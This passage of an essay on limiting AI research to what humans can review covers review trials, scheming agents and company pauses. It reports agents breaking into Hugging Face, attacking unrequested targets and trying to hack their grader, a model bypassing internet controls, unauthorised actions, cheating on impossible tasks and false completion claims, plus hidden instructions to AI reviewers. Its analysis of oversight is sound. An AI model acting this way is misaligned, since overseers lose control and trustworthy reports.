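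Reviewers can also use AI to improve their own reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The trial split the submitted papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were due to get AI feedback. For each selected review, two language models drafted suggestions, another merged the drafts, a fourth removed trivial or inaccurate points, and a fifth formatted the rest. If the suggestions passed automated tests, the system posted them an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, and the reviewer could ignore them.

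Of the 18,946 reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. That comparison leaves out reviews that the system judged good enough already and those whose feedback failed the tests. Counting all 22,467 reviews assigned to the feedback group, at least 22% changed, so the effect is real. In 100 pairs of old and revised reviews, two AI researchers who did not know which was which preferred the revision 89% of the time. (The pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.)

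The trial measured whether reviews became clearer. The system looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks, and it had instructions not to add new criticisms. Nobody measured whether reviewers caught more faults in the papers. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Thakkar and colleagues did show that the feedback was quick and cheap. It took a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $10,000 for the whole conference.

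AI reviews are easy to produce, but they are also easy to game. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and records and found that generating reviews scales up easily, while validating the evidence in a paper still takes a lot of work. People have found instructions to AI reviewers hidden in public manuscripts. In controlled studies, authors who repeatedly consulted an AI reviewer could raise their scores without improving the science. Testing an AI reviewer on papers whose authors had never encountered it can therefore overstate how reliable it will be. The same problem would arise if a company trained its agents on whether the AI reviewer approved their work.

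Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, add that automated reviews can be coherent but too lenient, though the agent's own AI reviewer in the test by Kirgis and colleagues never recommended acceptance. Ding and colleagues looked for published research systems with a working check built into their loop. Nine of the 24 they examined ran the whole research cycle on their own. Of these, seven had loops that consisted of mechanical reruns, and one had a check that only its developers vouched for. The ninth, the only one with an outside check, predates language models and tested its ideas by physical measurement.

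### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Adding an AI reviewer to a human one helps most when they make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of faults and their mistakes are independent, 4% of faults (20% of 20%) escape both. If the AI reviewer instead misses 80% of the faults that the person misses and 5% of those the person catches, it still misses 20% of all faults, but 16% escape both. A test of the AI reviewer on its own would give the same score in both cases.

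The share of faults that both reviewers miss is the share the person misses multiplied by the share of those that the AI reviewer also misses. Throughout the table, the person misses 20% of faults.

| Share of the person's misses that the AI reviewer also misses | Faults that escape both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 40 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 67% | 133 |
| 80% | 160 |
| 100% | 200 |

Anthropic's retrospective test measured almost exactly the quantity in the first column. Every bug in the sample had already got past the company's engineers, and the AI reviewer would have missed about 67% of them. If that held generally, the AI reviewer would cut escaped faults from 200 to 133 per 1,000. That is useful, but still far more than the 40 expected if the AI's misses were independent of the engineers'. Bugs serious enough to cause an incident may be harder to spot than most, so the true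 miss rate could be lower.

Running more copies of the same reviewer does not catch the faults that every copy misses. Suppose every copy of a model misses the same 15% of faults, and each copy independently misses about 6% of the rest. One copy then misses about 20% of all faults, and ten copies together still miss 15%. If the copies' mistakes were fully independent, ten copies together would miss about one fault in ten million.

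Similarly, if an AI agent checks its own work before submitting it, the remaining faults are ones it could not see, and a reviewer that is a copy of the agent is likely to miss them too. Anthropic describes the code in its retrospective test as the work of its engineers, so the third of the faults that Claude would have caught were mostly human mistakes. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well Claude catches its own mistakes, and Claude now writes most of the company's code. According to roon, OpenAI's staff already have one copy of a model review another copy's code.

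### A convincing but wrong safety assessment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the fullest version of this worry in May 2026. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers a plan in which each generation of agents does the safety research on the next. People first confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning that it does not pursue a hidden goal. Agent 0 then helps gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. At each step, somebody combines the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next agent is not to be scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the agent and puts it to work on its successor.

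The argument assumes that no agent sabotages anything. The assessment can still be badly wrong if the research contains unnoticed errors, or if the person or agent combining the evidence treats related results as independent.

The paper's example is ten pieces of research that each suggest the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why agents behave as they do. To use invented numbers, suppose the company begins by thinking that the agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each result is twice as likely to appear if the agent is safe. Ten independent results would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 1,000. If the shared theory means that the ten results carry no more information than one, the chance is still 1 in 3, even if none of the ten papers contains a mistake.

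The paper predicts that alignment will involve more fuzzy tasks, such as weighing this kind of evidence, than capabilities work will. A team trying to make a model better at mathematics can give it a mathematics test, but nobody can safely test a dangerous model by putting it where it could do real harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from these.

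Human researchers face the same difficulty, and the paper concedes that they share biases too, but it argues that agents would make the problem worse. Some mistakes slip through because training rewards whatever reviewers approve. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers do not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model also share weights, training data and whatever flaws their training rewarded, and they can produce so much research that the links between results become hard to trace.

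The paper cites developers' figures that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. But people can catch these errors fairly easily today. The paper also gives reasons to expect more correlation among AI researchers than among human ones, but does not measure it. A supporter of AI review could accept this whole argument and still think the effect is too small to matter.

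The objection is also weaker for most AI research than for safety assessments, because later work can expose errors in research. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Similarly, the next team to use a training recipe that does not work will get poor results. But if an assessment wrongly calls a dangerous model safe, the company finds out by deploying the model and may not be able to correct the mistake. As a rough guide, an AI company can let AI reviewers take over where later research would expose their mistakes, but not where deployment would. The guide is imperfect, since the faulty language filter looked like ordinary code.

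### Remedies and their limits

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* rejects training agents on people's judgements of the agents' safety research as a solution, because those judgements are unreliable. It considers two other ways to train agents for fuzzy tasks.

One way to prepare AI agents for tasks that people can't grade is to train them on related tasks that people can grade, and rely on the skill carrying over. A company might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. Checking whether the skill has carried over also requires someone to grade the harder task, which people couldn't do to begin with.

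The alternative is scalable oversight, including debate, in which people judge small parts of a task and the method combines their judgements. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, has doubts about the method even though he helped propose debate in 2018 and has good reason to want it to work. Some of the small parts will be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one, but breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Combining the answers is harder, because debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows from the last, while a safety assessment is a collection of probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody has worked out.

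The paper also suggests more modest improvements. Companies could choose and train their judges better, make agents point out the decisions a result depends on, or have experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Engineers who certify dangerous machinery have methods for mapping which pieces of evidence depend on each other, and some of these might transfer. To reduce the amount people have to review, an agent could periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that carry the same information. Another agent would then try to predict the original findings from the new studies alone, which would show how much information they had kept. People could read the few studies properly, but any error common to the original research would probably appear in them too.

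Researchers could test some of these methods now. They could choose questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, give the non-experts different kinds of AI help, and use the experts' answers to see which kind helped most. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a set of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI help.

Such tests would also need to vary how much more capable the system under review is than its reviewer. The main test in Anthropic's weak-to-strong trial used only one weak model and one stronger one, so it could not show whether supervision gets harder as the gap grows. To find out, researchers would have to pair the same supervisor with increasingly strong models. People who expect AI reviewers to keep up need those results more than another demonstration at a fixed gap.

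### Combining the work of many agents

Adding reviewers increases capacity only if somebody can combine their findings. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, makes a related point about research in general in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He objects to economic models in which doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

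He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the amount of research effort or the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and combining it. Anthropic's agent teams, which let many agents work on one project, are an example. What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, they never hold research back, and the usual predictions of an explosion in technology stand.
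- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary growth, automation may make progress faster without making it speed up indefinitely.

Trammell does not discuss human review. But combining work includes deciding which results are sound enough to build on, so a company that requires review could count its reviewers, human or AI, among the things that must keep pace. AI reviewers keep up in the most optimistic case and fall behind by different amounts in the others.

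Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many AI researchers can work together, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs without years of training. Companies might also learn to make their agents' thinking more varied than people's. But better tools for combining research must themselves be researched, and that work can absorb only so much effort at a time. And today's agents are much less varied than a human team. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

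Copies of a model coordinate easily because they start from the same weights, but for the same reason they are poor at catching each other's mistakes. A company that used very different models as reviewers would lose some of that coordination, and people might have to settle more disagreements between the models.

Trammell wants researchers to give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see when extra agents stop helping. A company could test review the same way, by keeping the number of authors constant, adding AI reviewers, and counting how many planted faults the reviewers still missed. If the count levelled off after a few reviewers, adding computing power would do little to improve review.

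### Who checks the reviewers

People who expect AI review to keep up think companies can make AI reviewers independent enough of the AI systems whose work they check. A company might use a reviewer from another company, one trained on different data, or one that sees the code without the author's explanation. Critics reply that rival models learn from much of the same text and from similar human ratings, so they may still miss the same faults. Companies could settle much of this disagreement by measuring how often two models miss the same known faults.

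Somebody must also check whether the AI reviewers are any good. If another AI system does this, the same question arises about that system. If people do it, they can sample what the reviewers approved, which is far less work than reviewing everything. Suppose 1% of approved contributions contain a serious fault, and people check 100 contributions a week and catch half of the faults in them. They will find at least one fault in about 39% of weeks. Over a few months, that is enough to notice if the AI reviewers get much worse.

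A review limit could survive if the company accepted AI-approved work only while people could keep up with sampling it. This might satisfy supporters of the limit who mainly want to catch faults, depending on how many faults both the AI reviewers and the human samplers miss, but it would not satisfy those who care mainly about accountability.

Checking a sample of the work cannot reveal faults that the checkers also miss, and planting faults tests reviewers only on the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. Advocates of AI review expect the remaining faults to show up later, when something built on the faulty work breaks. Critics expect some to stay hidden until a company has used that work to train a model and trusted the model.

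## The case that competition will override any limit

If one company limits its research to what people can review, its rivals may still accept their agents' work unread. Those rivals would finish their next models sooner and win customers, researchers and investors. The cautious company would then have to relax its rule or fall behind. Either way, the most capable models would come from work that nobody had examined.

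People who make this argument may think review is useful, but they claim that a company that insists on it alone will fall too far behind its competitors. The pressure is stronger in AI research than in most industries, because a better model also helps build the next one. A drug company that finishes a trial a month late loses a month of sales, while an AI company that finishes a model a month late also does the next month's research with weaker agents.

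### When waiting pays

Suppose two equally strong companies each decide whether to wait for their reviewers or skip review. If both wait, each has a position worth 10, in arbitrary units. If only one skips review, it gains 3 by getting ahead, and the company that waited loses 5 because staff and investors leave companies that fall behind. If both skip, neither gets ahead.

Skipping review also costs a company something whatever its rival does, through faulty models, lost customers or lawsuits. The table shows the results when this cost is 1 and when it is 4, with A's result first and B's second.

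| A's choice | B's choice | Skipping costs 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | Skipping costs 4 (assurance game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Wait | Skip | 5, 12 | 5, 9 |
| Skip | Wait | 12, 5 | 9, 5 |
| Skip | Skip | 9, 9 | 6, 6 |

When skipping carries a loss of 1, A does better by skipping whether B waits or skips. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B waits, and 9 instead of 5 if B skips. The same is true for B, so both skip and get 9, although both would have got 10 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that B is waiting doesn't remove A's incentive to skip, because A still gains 2 by skipping.

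When skipping reduces a company's payoff by 4, A prefers to wait if B waits (10 against 9) and to skip if B skips (6 against 5). This is an assurance game, in which both companies can hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 5 + 5*q* from waiting and 6 + 3*q* from skipping, so A should wait only if *q* is above one half. A needs more confidence in each rival when there are more of them. If A has five, and any one of them could take the lead by skipping, A needs to be about 87% sure that each will wait (0.87⁵ is about 0.5, assuming they decide independently).

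The numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for other values. If a company would lose less by skipping review than it would gain by getting ahead, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss from skipping review lies between that gain and the loss from falling behind, they are in an assurance game. If it exceeds both, a company should wait even when its rivals don't.

People who disagree about the danger of unreviewed work will also disagree about whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects a few more bugs will think they are. Someone who expects a company's own models to escape its control may think that skipping review would hurt the company more than any lead would help it. But a company counts only the damage it would suffer itself, and if a rival is already taking the same risk, holding back removes only part of the danger.

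### Anthropic's reasoning in June

In June Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. But a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up might leave everyone less safe. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this "accomplishes much less" because it would only change which company was in front.

Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would behave this way. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, paraphrases the position as "We cannot stop unless you stop, but we think both of us should stop," and calls it basic game theory.

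A joint pause would need several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which removed a class of American and Soviet missiles, as evidence that rivals can verify each other's compliance. But the institutions and trust behind treaties like that took decades to build. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead.

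This reasoning has two weaknesses. It assumes that the company using it is more careful than its rivals, which every company can believe about itself. It also excuses everyone for as long as one developer refuses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a sceptical software engineer, repeats the engineer's earlier description of the June position as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

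### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic provided a clear case of competition overriding a limit this year. It had promised to hold models back if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, but it dropped the promise in February and has not restored it. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to the news site Futurism. According to the website Attack of the Fanboy, the new policy promises a delay only if Anthropic believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy also commits Anthropic to matching or beating its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic therefore has no obligation to delay when it is behind, and if it delays long enough to lose the lead, the obligation ends.

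Anthropic also held back its most capable model, Mythos, from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." But the delay applied only to sales. Anthropic's own staff had Mythos Preview by March, when the median estimate among 130 research employees was that it let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Holding back a release costs revenue, but it doesn't slow the research that a review limit is meant to slow.

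The summer's pauses followed security failures. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August.

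Anthropic then disclosed its own pause. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused only its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

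In September the companies asked for limits that would bind everyone. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's appeal on 9 September. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and that a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

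Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had taken the opposite view two days earlier. The agreement did not stop anyone from releasing models. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

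OpenAI's longest pause followed another incident, on 20 September, in which an internal model got past security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training and testing of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Its November essay gives no end date, but thezvi reported late that month that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. The pause on at least some of this work had therefore probably lasted two months or less.

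OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No incident had been reported. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 to the public instead, within about two months.

Rivals did not wait for OpenAI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

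On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) against theft. Business Standard reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if the work is not far enough along by January. The company also introduced its 14-day wait before a new frontier model may do capabilities research, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

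Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of 26 October. In the same filing, the company listed among its risks that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors.

This record contradicts the strongest version of the race argument, in which no company holds back unless its rivals do. OpenAI stopped valuable work in September while Google kept releasing models, and Anthropic went from rejecting unilateral commitments in February to making a small one in November. But the companies gave up little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Eli Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because its other research continues. He thinks the model behind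 this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Nobody has yet seen what a leading company would do if holding back delayed it by months.

### Whether any of this depended on review

The companies began these pauses in response to security breaches, a failed safety test, the risk of theft and weak detection of misuse. No pause began because agents had produced more work than people could read, and none ended when the reviewers had caught up. A company can have security, safety testing and misuse detection under control while its staff approve code they haven't read.

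The November measures come closest to a review limit. According to Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad*, Anthropic wants to assess whether it can properly supervise a technical advance before using it in training. If the company applied that test strictly, it would hold back a useful training method until its staff could oversee the result. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to areas such as security and oversight, which would increase its review capacity.

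The 14-day wait gives researchers time to study a new model, but it ends whether or not they have understood the model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

A review limit would also be harder to keep under competitive pressure than the pauses of 2026. A company that stops after its agents attack another company can easily explain the pause to investors, and expects to start again within weeks. A review limit would hold back useful work every week, even when nothing had gone wrong, and the more incidents it prevented, the less evidence the company would have that the limit was needed.

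### What could make waiting worthwhile

Supporters of a limit reply that being careful can also be a competitive advantage. In the payoff table, anything that raises the penalty for skipping review from 1 to 4 turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and raising it further would make waiting the better choice even against a rival that skips review.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives recruitment as an example of what he calls the race to the top. Many people join Anthropic because it follows some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

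Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but doubts it makes up for the speed. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them. A company that races for the lead to set an example also encourages others to race.

Customers could reward AI companies for reviewing their research if they could see the review. A bank that lets an agent change its payment software has good reason to ask whether anyone understood how the AI company built the model. But the bank can observe only how the agent behaves, and an agent built on unreviewed work often behaves well for a long time. Share prices also give little evidence of whether investors reward review. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had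 to buy the stock that day.

Legal liability could address faults that customers can't see. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. A company that merged a faulty data filter that nobody had read would then have a weak defence in court, and an insurer could charge it more. Thezvi agrees that companies should stay liable, but thinks liability isn't enough because the incentives don't line up. For instance, a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns, so it has little financial reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

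Legislation would work more directly, by penalizing companies that skip review. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company gains 2 by skipping review when its rival waits and 4 when its rival skips. An expected penalty of more than 2 would turn the situation into an assurance game, in which waiting is the better choice if the rival also waits. An expected penalty of more than 4 would make waiting better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the fines have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

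Amodei now supports legislation because, as Diario TI reports, a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine, and he wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. A law would also help with antitrust concerns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a fear inside AI companies that working together on safety would bring antitrust scrutiny, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

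A rule that restrains a few large companies can also protect them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules, and that nobody would check the officials who enforce them. A review requirement could protect large companies if regulators judged companies by how many reviewers they employed, since only rich companies could hire hundreds. It would do less harm if each company's obligation grew with the number of agents it ran.

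### What governments have required so far

No government yet requires a company to slow its research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but Business Standard notes that neither law limits how quickly models can improve themselves. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei had concluded by June that such transparency laws, including a similar bill in Illinois, were no longer enough. Thezvi adds that a company can submit one framework to satisfy the law and follow another, and that Anthropic has already written separate documents for the two purposes.

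*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in early June the White House issued an executive order on AI security, OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, and two members of Congress from different parties circulated a draft Great American AI Act. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind roughly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release, and that some body should be able to restrict access to dangerous ones. Such tests would not show whether anyone had read the research that produced a model.

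The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so the only consequence it adds for skipping review is embarrassment. The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. That could help one side learn that the other's agents had escaped, but neither side would learn from it how fast the other's research was moving.

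In June, Parekh recalls, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and it later restricted OpenAI's. An order like that can impose a limit in a day, but if it applies to one company first, that company's rivals get a head start. The speed limit Amodei wants would apply to every frontier company in the country at once.

### Checking what rivals do

A company can rely on its rivals' restraint only if somebody can check it. Amodei proposes that embedded evaluators do this checking. These are outsiders to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-like access. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and calls them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Thezvi reports that neither company has yet fully kept this promise, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

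Without such access, even a simple delay is hard to confirm. Tech Trenches observes that no outsider saw Anthropic's original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The 14-day wait is even harder to confirm because it exempts safety research, and the company decides what qualifies. An agent that finds a way to make training more stable, for example, arguably helps both safety and capabilities.

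A review limit is the hardest of the three to verify, because attention leaves less evidence than a training run. An evaluator could look for signs of poor review, such as a 2,000-line change approved in three minutes, or audit a sample of the work. These checks would detect a company that had stopped trying, but would be less likely to detect one whose reviewers open every file, wait a plausible time and approve without checking the work.

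The evaluators must also be able to report what they find. If METR discovered that one company's staff were approving code without reading it, it could warn the other companies only if it were allowed to publish the finding. Companies usually control what evaluators may publish about confidential work, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. A regulator with access to every company could keep the details secret and still penalise a company that cheated, which is another argument for a law.

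No agreement places American evaluators inside Chinese companies or Chinese evaluators inside American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's proposal for a verified international pause as an extremely complex form of arms control.

### How much of a lead a limit would use up

Even if rivals don't hold back, a company or country can keep a limit for as long as its lead lasts. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. How long a review limit could last then depends on how quickly it would use up leads of that size.

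Lifland estimates that if the leading companies kept a 14-day waiting period throughout the automation of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five. These are medians of very wide ranges, and he assumes the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

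Nobody has published a similar estimate for a review limit, which would slow research continuously. If a company works at a fraction *s* of its rival's speed, it loses 1 − *s* months of its lead every month. The table shows how long two leads would last.

| Effect of the limit on research speed | Time to lose a 3-month lead | Time to lose a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 30 months | 60 months |
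| 25% slower | 12 months | 24 months |
| 50% slower | 6 months | 12 months |

The calculation assumes that a slowdown by the leader would not slow the rival, which may be wrong for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind American companies and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow closely. They see which techniques work and train on the outputs of American models, so they would have less to learn from if the leader slowed down. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing or on automated research to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

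Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is also fairly relaxed about competition. He puts the American advantage in AI computing at about nine to one, and argues that as AI takes over more of the research, more computing power increasingly means faster progress. He considers ways this could go wrong: China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it by accident.

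His argument applies better to a waiting period than to a review limit. Once a wait is over, a country with nine times the chips can run nine times as many agents and catch up. Under a review limit, the extra agents only lengthen the queue of work awaiting review, because chips do not add human reviewers. The United States would then be competing on the number and skill of its reviewers, and it has no nine-to-one advantage there because China has many qualified engineers. It would keep more of its advantage if AI systems could do most of the reviewing, but supporters of a limit based on human review may not accept that.

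Even people who agree on the size of the lead disagree about how much of it to give up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the implicit answer is always "further," so a growing lead may never be enough to permit a limit. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead would allow, and would rather pause early and use the time to negotiate with China.

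Leads between American companies are shorter, so the ability to check on rivals matters more. A company that was three months ahead, and whose review limit slowed its research by 25%, could keep the limit for about a year without knowing what its rivals were doing. After that it would need evidence that they were reviewing their work too, or a law that made them do it.

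## Whether review slows the work or is thinned to keep up

How much a review limit would slow a company's research depends on what happens now when agents produce more changes than reviewers can read properly. If the changes wait in a queue until someone has read them properly, review already sets the pace, and a limit would mostly formalize existing practice. If reviewers instead spend less time on each change, research keeps its pace, and a limit would slow it.

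Suppose ten reviewers, each with 10 hours a week, together receive 100 changes a week and spend an hour on each change. If agents start delivering 200 a week, the reviewers can still spend an hour on each and let the backlog grow by 100 changes a week, or they can review all 200 and spend half an hour on each. Teams can also do some of both, and the data on open-source AI projects suggest that they have.

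### Work that waited

The clearest measurement of waiting comes from a 2026 study by Chen and Stratton. Where AI raised output, the amount of code rose by 30%, but the time to review and merge it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and the amount of completed software did not rise significantly.

Under Little's law, a rule about queues, the number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one spends there. If 30% more code means 30% more changes, and each takes 49% longer, then about 1.9 times as many changes are open at once. We would expect this increase in unfinished work, with no clear gain in finished software, if review were limiting output.

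But a longer wait doesn't mean that anyone read more carefully, since a change can wait ten days and then get a five-minute glance. Part of the delay may come from tests, or from authors who are slow to answer comments because they are busy writing more code. A rise that isn't statistically significant may still be real, though small. It is unclear how far the result applies to research, because a code change usually can't take effect until someone approves it, whereas a team can act on an experimental finding as soon as it reads the summary.

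Nearly half of the 637 researchers in a Google survey also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. That supports the general idea that AI produces suggestions faster than people can deal with them, but it is weak evidence about review, because an untested hypothesis hasn't reached a reviewer yet. The researchers may be short of time, equipment or computing power.

Anthropic has called human code review a new bottleneck. In the sentence that Bodkin and colleagues quote from its June report, it is more cautious, predicting that review "will become the bottleneck" if engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Engineers could keep up by reading faster or by reading less, so review might avoid becoming the bottleneck only because it had become less thorough.

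Some changes submitted to open-source AI projects also wait for review. Bodkin and colleagues counted 72,290 pull requests in the first quarter of 2024, of which 75% merged within eight weeks. In the second quarter of 2026 they counted 285,088, of which 57% merged in that time. The rest include changes that maintainers rejected or authors abandoned, so not all of them were still waiting. The number of people submitting changes also rose fourfold, and maintainers may have good reason to reject newcomers' changes.

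By contrast, review hardly slowed established contributors. Bodkin and colleagues followed 337 project members who submitted work regularly in every quarter of the study. The median member submitted 2.83 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, and merged 2.73 times as much.

### Work that got less reading

To find out whether people read that extra code or approved it without reading it, Bodkin and colleagues examined merged pull requests in 2,135 public repositories (shared stores of code) belonging to 224 organisations. They included every public repository from 179 AI developers, but only the repositories about AI from 45 larger organisations, such as Google and Microsoft. They compared the nine months to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes.

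A change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation. Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group because each had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter with the help of automation.

| Type of merged change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
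|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
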